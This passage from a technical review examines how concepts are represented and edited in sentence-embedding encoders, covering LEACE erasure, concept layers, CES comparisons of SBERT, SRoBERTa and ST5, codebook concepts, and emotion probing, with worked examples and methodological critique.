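Kang and colleagues also took each query's most active feature and raised it in the passages already marked as relevant. With a large enough increase, a relevant passage ranked first for every query. This result is weaker than it looks, because adding a component of the query to the relevant passages is almost bound to make them more similar to it, whatever the feature is called. In the reverse test, they raised features of the relevant passages in the query. The search score improved at first, then dropped when the change became too large.

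One example from Kang and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the features' names match their effects. For a query about the main purpose of a university education, raising a feature for jobs and wages increased the job-related passages in the top five results from two to three. Raising a feature for learning and growth increased the passages about learning from three to five. Kang and colleagues caution that the link between features and search results remains correlational, so a given edit may not have the desired effect.

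One can also decode an edited embedding back into text to see unintended changes. O'Neill and colleagues mention work of this kind from 2024. It requires a matching decoder, which search encoders such as E5 lack. In one example, raising a feature for nautical terms turned a sentence about research on knowledge and creative work into one about ships and sailors, but much of the original wording also changed. Raising a feature for French produced a passage in faulty French. These examples are hand-picked, and there is no count of how often an edit changed only what the feature's name suggests.

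### A concept space inside the encoder

In all these experiments, the edit takes place after the encoder has finished. Bidusa and Markovitch, in *Concept Layers*, put the concept space inside the encoder, so that its later layers receive only what the concept scores preserve. They split the network into an early part g and a late part h. A text's internal vector is l = g(t), and the new network computes

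output = h(M⁺M l)

The matrix M turns the embedding l into concept scores, as in CES, and the pseudo-inverse M⁺ turns the scores back into a vector. When there are fewer concepts than dimensions and the concept embeddings are linearly independent, M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹. The product M⁺M l is the part of l that lies in the space spanned by the concept embeddings.

For example, the happy football report has the vector (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), with sentiment in the third position. Its scores on SPAIN = (1, 0, 0) and TEAMS = (0.28, 0.96, 0) are 0.60 and 0.78. Converting these scores back into a vector gives (0.6, 0.64, 0), where the sentiment component is now zero.

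Bidusa and Markovitch used 100 concepts in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose internal vectors have 384 dimensions, so the conversion discards at least 284 dimensions. To compensate, they retrained h to imitate the original network's vectors at each later stage and left g unchanged, a step they call "welding". The table gives results for a concept layer between the last two of the encoder's six layers, with separate concepts for each collection.

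| | AG News | Yelp reviews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original encoder | 91.6% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy with the concept layer and a new classifier | 91.9% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy with the concept layer and the old classifier | 90.9% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Agreement between the new and original classifiers | 95.9% | 94.4% | 98.8% |

The concept layer barely reduces accuracy, but this doesn't show that the concept names are right. Random concepts can also preserve much of a vector, and retraining would help them too. Bidusa and Markovitch don't report a control with random concepts.

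The Yelp result suggests that the scores carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe. The task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but the 100 concepts are subjects such as "Pubs", "Vegetarian cuisine" and "Potato museums", and none stands for praise or complaint. Since h receives only these scores, they must contain information about sentiment.

### Choosing concepts by variance

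Bidusa and Markovitch find their concepts by searching Wikipedia's category graph, as Simhi and Markovitch did, but with a different rule. Selective deepening expands the concept with the highest average score. The new algorithm looks for subcategories whose scores vary more from text to text than their parent's. For a category c with subcategory s, the gain is

VG(c, s) = Var(s) − Var(c)

where Var is the variance of a concept's scores over a set of guiding texts. Suppose "Food" scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three reviews, which gives a variance of about 0.007. If "Cuisine" scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its variance is 0.06 and its gain about 0.053. "Salt museums", with 0.3 on all three, has a negative gain.

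The algorithm starts from the root of the graph and keeps only subcategories whose gain exceeds a threshold. It expands the category with the highest average gain first. When no candidates remain, it lowers the threshold, below zero if necessary, and continues until it has 100 concepts. The guiding texts can come from one task, or from a general collection to produce a concept set for wider use.

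A concept with high variance separates the texts, but it may add nothing to the concepts already chosen. The list for AG News contains "Sport by year", "Sports by year", "Sport by decade" and "Sports by decade". Such near-duplicates take up places on the list and make edits unstable.

Bidusa and Markovitch edit a text by multiplying one concept score by a factor below 1 before converting the scores back to a vector. The other scores stay the same, so the vector must move in a direction perpendicular to all the other concepts. In the football example, halving SPAIN to 0.30 while keeping TEAMS at 0.78 gives the vector (0.30, 0.73, 0). The sport coordinate rises from 0.64 to 0.73 to offset the lower Spain coordinate. If two concept embeddings have a cosine of 0.99, lowering one score by 0.1 while keeping the other fixed moves the vector by about 0.7, which is a drastic change for a vector of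 length 1.

The only intervention reported reduces "Economy" in the Yelp model, with the aim of recommending places to a user who doesn't mind high prices. The three example reviews praise the food or service, or at least find it acceptable, but complain about the price. After the edit, the classifier's output changed from negative to positive for all three. The score for "Trade", which is also on the list, stayed the same, so the edit did not remove everything related to money.

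Three selected reviews show that the edit can change the classifier's output, but they don't show that it specifically removes price complaints. Mixed reviews may lie close to the classifier's boundary, where almost any change to the embedding could change the result. A better test would be to count how many price complaints and how many other complaints change class, then repeat the edit with an irrelevant concept such as "Archaeology".

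### Removing language from an embedding

More systematic evidence comes from properties for which researchers have labels, such as a text's language or source. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a labelled concept while changing the vectors as little as possible. It finds the matrix P that minimises the average of

‖Px − x‖², subject to Cov(Px, c) = 0

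where c is the label and Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities vary together.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to ten encoders in *The Medium Is Not the Message*. In one multilingual search, a document's counterpart in another language came first 18% of the time before they removed language and 83% of the time after. When they removed the source from a mixture of bills, newspaper articles and executive orders, automatic clusters matched the texts' topics better for all ten encoders. These results show that language and source affect similarity scores across many texts, and that removing them has the expected effect.

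Removing one concept can still damage others. If most of a collection's texts about taxes are bills, removing "bill" may also remove part of "tax". Fan and colleagues note this risk, although they found no loss of performance on benchmark tasks outside the collections they used to fit the method.

In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features can replace the labels, using summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. They took an SAE trained on the embeddings, selected the 32 features that best matched automatic clusters of the texts, and applied LEACE to the texts' coordinates along those features' directions. They repeated the procedure with random features. The AUROC in the table shows how well a classifier can still recognise the language.

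| Removal method | AUROC, linear classifier | AUROC, neural network | Counterpart in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49% |
| LEACE with language labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 97% |
| LEACE with 32 selected SAE features | 0.616 | 0.838 | 91% |
| LEACE with 32 random SAE features | 0.630 | 0.842 | 91% |
| LEACE with 32 random directions | 0.819 | 0.913 | 92% |
| Projecting out the 32 selected features | 0.998 | 0.999 | 89% |

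Editing random SAE features improved the search almost as much as editing the selected ones, so choosing features that seemed to represent language contributed little. Even random directions improved the search just as much. Better search results after an edit are therefore poor evidence that the edited features represent the intended concept.

The last row shows that an edit can improve search while leaving the concept almost fully recoverable. Suppose German texts lie around (0.8, 0.3) and French texts around (−0.8, −0.3), with little spread. Setting the first coordinate to 0 brings the two groups much closer together, but the second coordinate still identifies the language. Even LEACE, when given the correct labels, left information that a neural network could use.

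Kiepura and colleagues also compared the SAE with a method that removes the directions along which the embeddings vary most. When both methods changed the vectors by the same amount, this one hid the language slightly better (0.600) but had a lower search score (88%). The size of an edit explains much of its effect, so controls need to change the vectors by the same amount as the edit they are compared with.

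Language is a broad property that strongly affects these embeddings, and the edits used 32 features at once. A single feature for jumping might be more specific. A test would remove it from many queries and compare the results with those from removing other active features of equal strength. If the jumping feature is more specific, removing it should lower the ranking of texts about jumping more than removing the other features does, without changing the order of the remaining texts any more.

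## How do SBERT, RoBERTa-based and T5-based encoders differ in their concepts?

CES scores depend on the encoder, so scoring the same text against the same concepts with several encoders shows where their embeddings differ. Simhi and Markovitch compared three encoders from 2019 to 2021, SBERT, SRoBERTa and ST5, using the 3,467 Wikipedia categories of C³. They used short names as inputs instead of sentences, so that the encoders had no context to resolve ambiguous names.

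### Two ambiguous names

"FC Barcelona" is a football club, but its name is also associated with Spain and Catalonia. The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Manhattan is also a part of New York. The table lists the top three concepts in order.

| Name | SBERT | SRoBERTa | ST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC Barcelona | Government of Spain; Spanish people; Catalan culture | Teams; Sport by city; Saints | Team sports; Sports teams; People in sports by organization |
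| Manhattan Project | City-states; New York City nightlife; Theatre by city | Military projects; New York City nightlife; Space programs | Nuclear technology; Nuclear power; Nuclear energy |

SBERT's concepts relate only to the places, and ST5's only to sport and nuclear technology. SRoBERTa's concepts for the Manhattan Project cover both the military programme and New York. SRoBERTa may place the single word "Saints" near sport because several sports clubs go by that name, which would explain what looks like a mistake.

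Simhi and Markovitch conclude that SBERT misses the sporting side of "FC Barcelona". The top three concepts alone can't establish this, because "Teams" might rank fourth. To check, they measured the cosine similarity between each name and two phrases, one for each side of its meaning. For "FC Barcelona", the phrases were "Miami Dolphin" (presumably the American football team) and "politics in Spain".

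| Cosine between | SBERT | SRoBERTa | ST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC Barcelona and "Miami Dolphin" | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| FC Barcelona and "politics in Spain" | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Manhattan Project and "nuclear bomb" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Manhattan Project and "New York" | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

SBERT places both names closer to the phrase about the place, while the RoBERTa-based and T5-based encoders place them closer to the phrase about sport or the bomb. These results match the encoders' concept lists.

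However, the check uses the same encoders and cosine similarity as CES, so it is not independent of it. "Politics in Spain" is also almost a rewording of "Government of Spain", so an encoder that places "FC Barcelona" near one will probably place it near the other. The check mainly shows that SBERT's result doesn't depend on the exact wording of one category.

The phrases also differ in more than their subject. "Miami Dolphin" and "FC Barcelona" both contain the name of a city, so some of their similarity may have nothing to do with sport. A fairer check would average over many phrases about sport that name no place and many about Spain that don't mention sport.

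### Two cases from the first version

The first version of the paper, from 2022, contains two comparisons about the British singer Amy Winehouse and Donald Trump that the later version leaves out.

| Name | SBERT | SRoBERTa | ST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Winehouse | Consortia; Inheritance; Chronicles | Celebrity; Lists of celebrities; Romance (genre) | Drugs; Alcohol abuse; Substance dependence |
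| Donald Trump | Presidency of the United States; Presidents; United States presidency timelines | Presidents; Celebrity; Christians | Presidency of the United States; Racism; Socialism |

SBERT's concepts for Amy Winehouse have no obvious connection to her. The cosines between her name and the two check phrases are also low, at 0.17 for "Jazz music" and 0.21 for "People that die by overdose of drugs". SBERT may have no useful embedding for her name, and CES would return the three nearest concepts even then.

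Simhi and Markovitch write that SRoBERTa represents her as a celebrity and a musician, but none of its top three concepts is about music. Its cosines with the check phrases are nearly equal, at 0.21 for jazz and 0.20 for overdoses. The evidence that ST5 focuses on drugs is stronger, because its cosines are 0.77 for overdoses and 0.71 for jazz.

All three encoders connect Donald Trump with the presidency, but only ST5 ranks "Racism" near the top of its concepts for him. A check of this result compares "Republican" with the ungrammatical phrase "Racism person". ST5's cosines are 0.778 and 0.780, and a difference of 0.002 is very weak evidence.

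A high score for "Racism" would also not mean that ST5 represents Trump as racist. An encoder can place a name near a subject because texts often discuss the two together, whether they accuse the person, defend him or report on a dispute. For example, ST5's third concept is "Socialism", which Trump opposes.

### How large is a gap of 0.04?

ST5's eight cosines in these checks all lie between 0.71 and 0.84, while SBERT's range from 0.17 to 0.74, so the same gap between two cosines can mean much more in one encoder than in another. The percentages in the table roughly adjust for this by dividing the size of each gap by the range of that encoder's eight cosines, which is 0.57 for SBERT, 0.20 for SRoBERTa and 0.13 for ST5. A positive gap means the name is closer to the phrase listed first.

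| Name and phrases | SBERT | SRoBERTa | ST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC Barcelona: sport, Spain | −0.15 (26%) | +0.10 (50%) | +0.04 (31%) |
| Manhattan Project: bomb, New York | −0.25 (44%) | +0.02 (10%) | +0.05 (38%) |
| Amy Winehouse: jazz, overdoses | −0.04 (7%) | +0.01 (5%) | −0.06 (46%) |
| Donald Trump: Republican, racism | +0.30 (53%) | +0.02 (10%) | −0.002 (2%) |

After this adjustment, ST5's gap of 0.04 for "FC Barcelona" is about as large as SBERT's gap of 0.15. SRoBERTa's gap of 0.02 for the Manhattan Project is small with or without the adjustment, which fits its mixed concept list. ST5's gap for Donald Trump remains negligible.

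Eight cosines between hand-picked phrases are a poor yardstick, though. It would be better to embed thousands of random pairs of texts with each encoder and express every cosine in standard deviations from the average:

z = (cosine − average) / standard deviation

Suppose random pairs in ST5 had an average cosine of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The cosines 0.79 and 0.75 would then have z-scores of 3.5 and 1.5, so the gap of 0.04 would be two standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the same gap would be only 0.8 standard deviations.

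Calibration makes the gaps comparable, but four selected names show only that the encoders can differ sharply. Measuring how often they do requires comparing them over whole collections of texts.

### Three sentences from news articles

Simhi and Markovitch also compared the encoders on the CNN sentences they had used to illustrate CES. They took the concepts from C*, the list refined for each article. The encoders differed most on "The bias in these AI systems presents a serious issue".

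| Rank | SBERT | SRoBERTa | ST5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflicts | Artificial intelligence | Artificial neural networks |
| 2 | Sexuality and gender-related prejudices | Machine learning | Machine learning |
| 3 | Global conflicts | Computing and society | Artificial intelligence |
| 4 | Political corruption | Intellectual competitions | Social systems |
| 5 | Anti-Islam sentiment | Information systems | Artificial life |

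Simhi and Markovitch suggest that SBERT gives more weight to the word "bias" in the sentence, while SRoBERTa and ST5 give more to "AI". None of SBERT's five concepts is about computing, and none of SRoBERTa's or ST5's is clearly about prejudice.

They judge that the encoders understood the other two sentences similarly, which is fair as far as the general subject goes. For "This is now a very contagious virus", SBERT ranks "Disease outbreaks" first, while the other two rank "Viruses" first. For the sentence about the search for life on Mars and ocean worlds, all three lists are mostly about space.

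SBERT's lists still differ from the other two further down. SRoBERTa and ST5 share four of their top five concepts for the virus sentence, but SBERT shares only "Disease outbreaks" with them. Its other four concepts are "Disasters", "Doomsday scenarios", "Hazards" and "Criminal procedure". For the Mars sentence, SBERT's top concept is "Atmosphere of Earth" and none of its top five mentions life, although the search for life is the sentence's main point.

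SBERT may be responding to the negative tone of the virus and AI sentences as much as to the word "bias". Both sentences describe something bad, and the concepts listed for SBERT are mostly about danger, conflict or wrongdoing. Two sentences are too few to settle this, but a neutral sentence about AI, such as "Many offices now use these AI systems", would help test it. If SBERT's top concepts were then about computing, the tone would be the more likely cause.

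Part of the difference may also come from the concept lists, since C* depends on the encoder used to build it. If each encoder built its own list, "Viruses" may be missing from SBERT's top five only because SBERT's list didn't include it. The comparisons over C³ avoid this problem.

### Different training data

The three encoders differ in both their training data and their underlying networks, so the choice of BERT, RoBERTa or T5 may not be the only reason their concepts differ.

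Sentence Transformers' *BERT base model (uncased) for Sentence Embeddings* (2020), the model card for the exact SBERT checkpoint, lists two collections of labelled entailment pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI. Sentence Transformers' *NLI Models* lists the same two for the whole family.

The Hugging Face page for SRoBERTa's checkpoint, *all-distilroberta-v1*, lists 21 training datasets. They include SNLI and MultiNLI, but also search queries, scientific papers, trivia questions and Simple English Wikipedia articles. According to a copy of the training table in GitHub's *Sentence-transformers*, Reddit comments account for about 726 million of the more than one billion training pairs, or just under two thirds.

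SRoBERTa was trained on less than half of these pairs. ATYUN's *all-distilroberta-v1*, a Chinese copy of the model card, describes 920,000 training steps with 512 pairs each, or about 471 million pairs. The developers drew from each collection with a set probability, so Reddit's share of the pairs used in training may differ from its share of the full pool.

These data could explain much of what CES found. Trivia questions and encyclopedia articles are full of names like "FC Barcelona" and "Manhattan Project", and they train an encoder to place a name near facts about the thing it names. Many entailment pairs describe everyday scenes, such as the soccer game with several males playing, and probably do little to help an encoder distinguish a football club from its city.

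Network size is a less likely explanation for the gap between SBERT and SRoBERTa. SBERT has 109 million parameters, according to PromptLayer's *bert-base-nli-mean-tokens*, and the network under SRoBERTa has 82 million. Yet SRoBERTa, the smaller encoder, links "FC Barcelona" to sport, and SBERT doesn't.

The networks also differ in their pretraining on plain text. According to Microsoft, DistilRoBERTa was trained on OpenWebTextCorpus, a collection of web pages about a quarter the size of RoBERTa's training data. RoBERTa is essentially BERT with a different training procedure and more text, so even a perfectly controlled comparison of the two would mostly measure the effect of pretraining rather than architecture.

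Existing models allow a better comparison. PromptLayer's *roberta-base-nli-mean-tokens* describes a RoBERTa encoder from the same series as SBERT, with the same pooling method and a name that indicates the same entailment data. Running CES on both would hold the sentence pairs constant. If the RoBERTa version also linked "FC Barcelona" to the Spanish government, the entailment data would be the more likely cause, whereas if it linked the club to team sports, the initial training would be. One could then train BERT on SRoBERTa's mixed pairs to see whether "Team sports" ranks higher.

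Capital letters could also matter. SBERT's checkpoint is "uncased", so it converts all text to lower case, while DistilRoBERTa distinguishes upper from lower case. SBERT therefore receives "ai" instead of "AI", and "manhattan project" without the capital P that distinguishes the historical name from any other project in Manhattan. This is easy to test by giving SRoBERTa the same names in lower case. If "Military projects" no longer ranked first, some of SBERT's errors could be due to the missing capitals.

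### Following a word through the layers

In the later version of their paper, Simhi and Markovitch also used CES to look inside a network. They traced the word "Government" through the layers of bert-base-uncased, an uncased BERT without SBERT's training on sentence pairs, and of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The idea is to take the text's vector at an intermediate layer and compute its cosine with each concept:

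score(t, c) = cos(hₗ(t), hₘ(c))

Here hₗ(t) is the vector of text t at layer l, and hₘ(c) is the vector of concept c's name at layer m. The concept vectors can come from the same layer as the text vector (m = l) or always from the last layer. The paper doesn't state which layer the concept vectors come from, and the choice affects how to interpret the scores.

Suppose a network has two layers and outputs two numbers per text. At layer 1, "Government" has the vector (1, 0), the concept "Politics" has (0.8, 0.6) and "Sports" has (0, 1). Layer 2 only rotates each vector 90 degrees counterclockwise, so they become (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0).

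| Text at | Concepts at | Politics | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | layer 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| layer 2 | layer 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| layer 1 | layer 2 | −0.6 | −1 |

The scores stay the same when the concepts come from the same layer as the text, which is correct because the relations between the words haven't changed. But when the concepts always come from layer 2, the score for "Politics" jumps from −0.6 to 0.8. A reader might conclude that the network computes the political meaning of "Government" in layer 2, even though that layer only rotates the space.

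Real networks are unlikely to rotate the space this much between neighbouring layers, because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. But small changes can add up over 12 layers, so scores based on final-layer concepts are least reliable in the early layers.

Using the same layer has its own drawback. The text "Government" is also the name of one of the 37 categories of C¹. If that category were on the list, its score would be exactly 1 at every layer because the text and the concept name would be identical, so only the other concepts' scores could change.

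The results would also be specific to these two networks. Unlike SBERT, neither was later trained on labelled entailment pairs, so a word's path through bert-base-uncased may differ from its path through SBERT.

### Discrete concepts across layers

Each layer adds to what it receives, so the same information can appear in several layers, and analyzing each layer alone may count it as several concepts. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* by learning concepts that connect a lower layer to a higher one. They applied their method, CLVQ-VAE, to layers 8 and 12 of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, and to two larger language models. The BERT and RoBERTa models were classifiers fine-tuned for specific tasks, not sentence encoders.

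The method processes each word's vector x from layer 8 in three steps:

1. It adjusts the vector slightly, z = (1 − α)x + α LN(Wx + b). W, b and α are learned, LN rescales the result, and α can't exceed 0.5, so at least half of the original vector remains.
2. It replaces z with the nearest vector in a learned list of 400, called a codebook. Each codebook vector serves as one concept.
3. A small transformer uses the codebook vectors of all the words to predict their original vectors at layer 12.

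Training reduces the prediction error at layer 12 and the distance between z and its codebook vector. The choice in the second step is partly random during training, so that more of the codebook comes into use. The method picks one of the five nearest vectors with probability

p(j) = exp(−dⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/τ)

where dⱼ is the squared distance to codebook vector j, and τ is 1. Suppose a codebook contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and z is (0.6, 0.8). The squared distances are 0.8 and 0.4, so training picks the two vectors with probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.60. After training, the method always picks (0, 1). A sparse autoencoder could describe the same vector as a mixture, with 0.6 of one feature and 0.8 of the other.

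Assigning one concept to each word simplifies the output but loses such mixtures. The transformer in step 3 compensates by also taking the adjusted layer-8 vectors as input, so a good prediction at layer 12 doesn't show that the 400 concepts contain everything the network passes on.

The concepts depend heavily on the classifier's task. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on movie reviews, the word "entertainment" maps to one codebook vector in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Of the words assigned to the first vector, 91% come from negative reviews, and of those assigned to the second, 97% come from positive reviews. A classifier trained to sort reviews by subject might not separate the two uses. This supports the suspicion that the training data account for much of the difference between SBERT and SRoBERTa.

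Garg and colleagues tested whether the concepts matter by removing them. For each text, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction and removed the direction of that word's codebook vector from the vector for the whole text. They then measured how much this lowered the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the unedited vectors. The table shows the drop as a percentage of the original accuracy, alongside results for three other methods.

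| Source of the concept | Movie reviews: RoBERTa | Movie reviews: BERT | Toxic comments: RoBERTa | Toxic comments: BERT | AG News: RoBERTa | AG News: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook, layers 8 and 12 | 93.2% | 35.6% | 32.8% | 18.0% | 86.4% | 13.0% |
| Codebook, layer 8 only | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 86.1% | 10.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, layers 8 and 12 | 50.3% | 43.5% | −0.6% | 7.3% | 54.9% | 55.2% |
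| Clusters of word vectors | 28.6% | 6.0% | 38.3% | 15.8% | 46.7% | 10.5% |

Connecting two layers helps only in some cases. For RoBERTa on movie reviews and AG News, the codebook from layer 8 alone does almost as well. Across all four models and three collections, CLVQ-VAE caused the largest fall in 5 of 12 cases, more often than any other method. In eight of nine configurations, removing the influential word's own concept did more damage than removing another concept from the codebook, so the effect is usually specific to the chosen direction.

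The largest fall in accuracy, from about 88% to 6% for RoBERTa on movie reviews, is hard to interpret as the removal of a concept. With two classes, a classifier with no information about the class would still be right about half the time. Swapping the answers of a classifier that is wrong 94% of the time would make it right 94% of the time, so the edited vectors still contain the information.

For example, suppose a classifier calls a review positive when 2x − 3y is above 0, and a positive review lies at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1). Their scores are 1 and −1, so both are classified correctly. Setting x to 0 moves the reviews to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and changes their scores to −3 and 3. Both are now misclassified, although y still separates them.

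People seem to learn something about the classifier from the word clouds that Garg and colleagues made from the concepts. Fourteen people saw only the words that shared a codebook vector with the most influential word and guessed RoBERTa's predictions for 19 movie reviews. Their guesses matched its predictions 78% of the time, compared with 54% for the clustering method. As in the experiment with CES concepts, RoBERTa had misclassified about half of the texts, so knowing the true class would not have been enough to guess its predictions.

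This study is better than the CES examples for comparing BERT with RoBERTa, because both networks learned from the same labelled texts. With the codebook method, the falls are much larger for RoBERTa, which might suggest that RoBERTa concentrates the class in fewer directions. But with the sparse autoencoder, the falls on AG News are almost identical, at 54.9% and 55.2%. The sparse autoencoder method removes up to ten directions at once, while the codebook method removes one. The contrast between the two networks therefore depends on the method used to find concepts and on how many directions are removed.

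## How can encoders be compared on many texts and concepts at once?

A systematic comparison uses every encoder to score the same texts against the same concepts. It also needs a scale that adjusts for each encoder's usual range of similarities, and a measure of how well the scores agree.

### Putting two encoders on one scale

Suppose two encoders score the sentence about a contagious virus on four concepts.

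| Concept | Encoder A | Encoder B | Rank in both | Standardised score in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Health | 0.40 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Law | 0.20 | 0.74 | 3 | −0.63 |
| Sports | 0.10 | 0.72 | 4 | −1.26 |

The raw scores differ by 0.46 on average, but the concepts are in the same order for both encoders. Applying the earlier z-score formula to each column (average 0.30 and standard deviation 0.158 for A, 0.76 and 0.032 for B) gives identical standardised scores, because B's scores are A's scores compressed into a higher, narrower range. Standardised scores preserve the relative size of the gaps between concepts, which ranks discard. If B's score for "Health" were 0.75, the ranks would not change, but the standardised scores would show "Health" close to "Law".

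The measure of agreement has to suit the scale. The ordinary correlation between the two raw columns is a perfect 1. Ciani and colleagues use a stricter measure, the concordance correlation coefficient:

ρ_c = 2ρσ_Aσ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B² + (μ_A − μ_B)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations. For the raw scores above, ρ_c is 0.04. ρ_c suits their study, which compares predicted emotion ratings with human ones, because a prediction on the wrong scale is an error there. It would mostly measure the difference in range if applied to raw cosines from two encoders.

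Broad concepts like "World" may score highly on every text. Standardising within one text does not correct for this, but standardising each concept over all the texts does. Suppose encoder B gives a text 0.79 on "World" and 0.78 on "Health". Over the whole collection, its scores for "World" average 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and its scores for "Health" average 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The text's standardised scores are then 0 for "World" and 2 for "Health", so it is unusually close to "Health" but no closer to "World" than average. However, these scores depend on the collection. In a set of medical abstracts, "Health" would score highly on every text and so no longer appear in the lists. Dividing by a very small standard deviation also magnifies noise.

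With thousands of concepts, the order of the low-scoring ones means little, so it can be better to compare only the top of each list. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of concepts on both lists by the number on at least one. For the virus sentence, SRoBERTa and ST5 shared four of their top five concepts, which gives 4/6 ≈ 0.67, while SBERT shared one with each of them, which gives 1/9 ≈ 0.11. Averaging the similarity over a large collection of texts would show how typical that sentence is. Correlating two encoders' scores for each concept over all texts shows which concepts they disagree about.

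Either figure needs a reference point, which one can get by running a single encoder twice, with a different wording of every concept name each time. If the agreement between the two runs is 0.70, then 0.65 between two encoders is close to the most one could expect.

### Comparing each encoder with itself

Comparing two kinds of change within one encoder also avoids the problem of scale. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) insert a single word into a sentence and measure the cosine between the original and the altered version. An inserted article ("a" or "the" in English, "de" or "het" in Dutch) should preserve the meaning, while an inserted "not" ("niet" in Dutch) should change it. They place the insertion before a randomly chosen word and create up to three altered versions of each kind per sentence.

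This gives two sets of cosines per encoder. Keuren and colleagues smooth each set into a curve, scale both curves to the same area and plot them together as Concept Separation Curves. The overlap is the area under both curves:

overlap = Σᵢ min(article(i), negation(i))

where i runs over cosine values from −1 to 1. Suppose 70% of the article cosines lie above 0.95 and 30% between 0.90 and 0.95, while the negation cosines split 20%, 50% and 30% over those two ranges and the one below. The overlap is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. An overlap of 0 means that the two kinds of change never produce the same cosine, and 1 means that the encoder's cosines do not distinguish them at all. Moving all of an encoder's cosines into a higher or narrower range would leave the overlap essentially unchanged, so the figure is comparable across encoders.

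The texts were 4,738 short Dutch descriptions of job skills, 94 English survey questions, and 2.56 million web sentences in each language. The "short" columns use only web sentences as short as the skill descriptions.

| Encoder | Dutch skills | Dutch web, short | Dutch web, all | English web, short | English web, all | English survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
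| FastText, Dutch | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| FastText, English | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GroNLP (Dutch BERT) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| SBERT model based on MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| RobBERT | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

GroNLP separates the two changes best on all three Dutch collections, and LaBSE does so on all three English ones. Overlap generally rises with sentence length because one extra word changes a long sentence less than a short one, so collections with different sentence lengths are not comparable.

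A low overlap does not prove that an encoder represents negation. TF-IDF only counts words and weights them by rarity, yet it scores 0.30 on the Dutch skills, well below FastText. It can separate "niet" from "de" because one is more common than the other. The overlap also doesn't show which sentences are closer to the originals. With FastText on the Dutch skills, the sentences with "niet" stayed closer than those with an article, the opposite of what would be expected if the encoder represented negation. Inserting "not" at a random position also often produces an ungrammatical sentence instead of a negation.

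The strangest results are for the MPNet-based model. Its two curves nearly coincide, and both have a second peak near −1, which means that adding a single word sometimes nearly reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model reacts more to the positions of words than to their content. However, an encoder that behaved like this would be nearly useless for finding similar texts, which is what SBERT models are for. A fault in the set-up seems at least as likely. The paper names no checkpoint, and the work it cites describes the MPNet network, not a sentence encoder built on it. It also lists RobBERT as an English model, although the title it cites calls RobBERT Dutch. These two rows are therefore a poor basis for ranking SBERT-type encoders.

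The method could be adapted to topics. Keuren and colleagues suggest replacing "drive a car" with "drive a boat" as the change of meaning and "applicant" with "he" as the neutral change. They did not try this, because such pairs are hard to generate automatically.

### Emotion in twelve current encoders

Emotion offers a broader test, because large collections of human ratings exist for it and topic lists such as Wikipedia's categories leave it out. Ciani and colleagues tested twelve encoders on three psychological theories, each with its own data:

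- Mehrabian and Russell describe emotions by valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal and dominance (feeling in control or not). The data are ratings of about 55,000 words and short phrases.
- Plutchik has eight primary emotions, including trust and anticipation. The data are intensity ratings for almost 6,000 words.
- Ekman has six basic emotions. The data are about 54,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels, to which the study adds a neutral class.

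Ciani and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and trained four kinds of predictor on each encoder's latent vectors: a linear model, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tested the predictors on the 20% of the data held out from training. With single words, a random split would make the test too easy, since "calm" might be in the training set and "peaceful" in the test set. They therefore used WordNet to group related words and kept each group on one side of the split.

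The table gives results for the neural network, which was usually the best predictor. The word scores are the share of the ratings' variance that the predictions explain, and the comment score is F1 averaged over the classes. Instruction-aware encoders accept a free-form description of the task along with the text, while task-tuned ones offer a few fixed settings.

| Encoder | Type | Valence, arousal, dominance (words) | Plutchik (words) | Ekman (comments) |
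|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM v2 | instruction-aware | 0.677 | 0.540 | 0.565 |
| Linq Embed Mistral | instruction-aware | 0.667 | 0.528 | 0.575 |
| OpenAI v3 Large | neither | 0.659 | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| Qwen3 8B | instruction-aware | 0.657 | 0.524 | 0.574 |
| LLaMA Nemotron 8B | instruction-aware | 0.653 | 0.523 | 0.549 |
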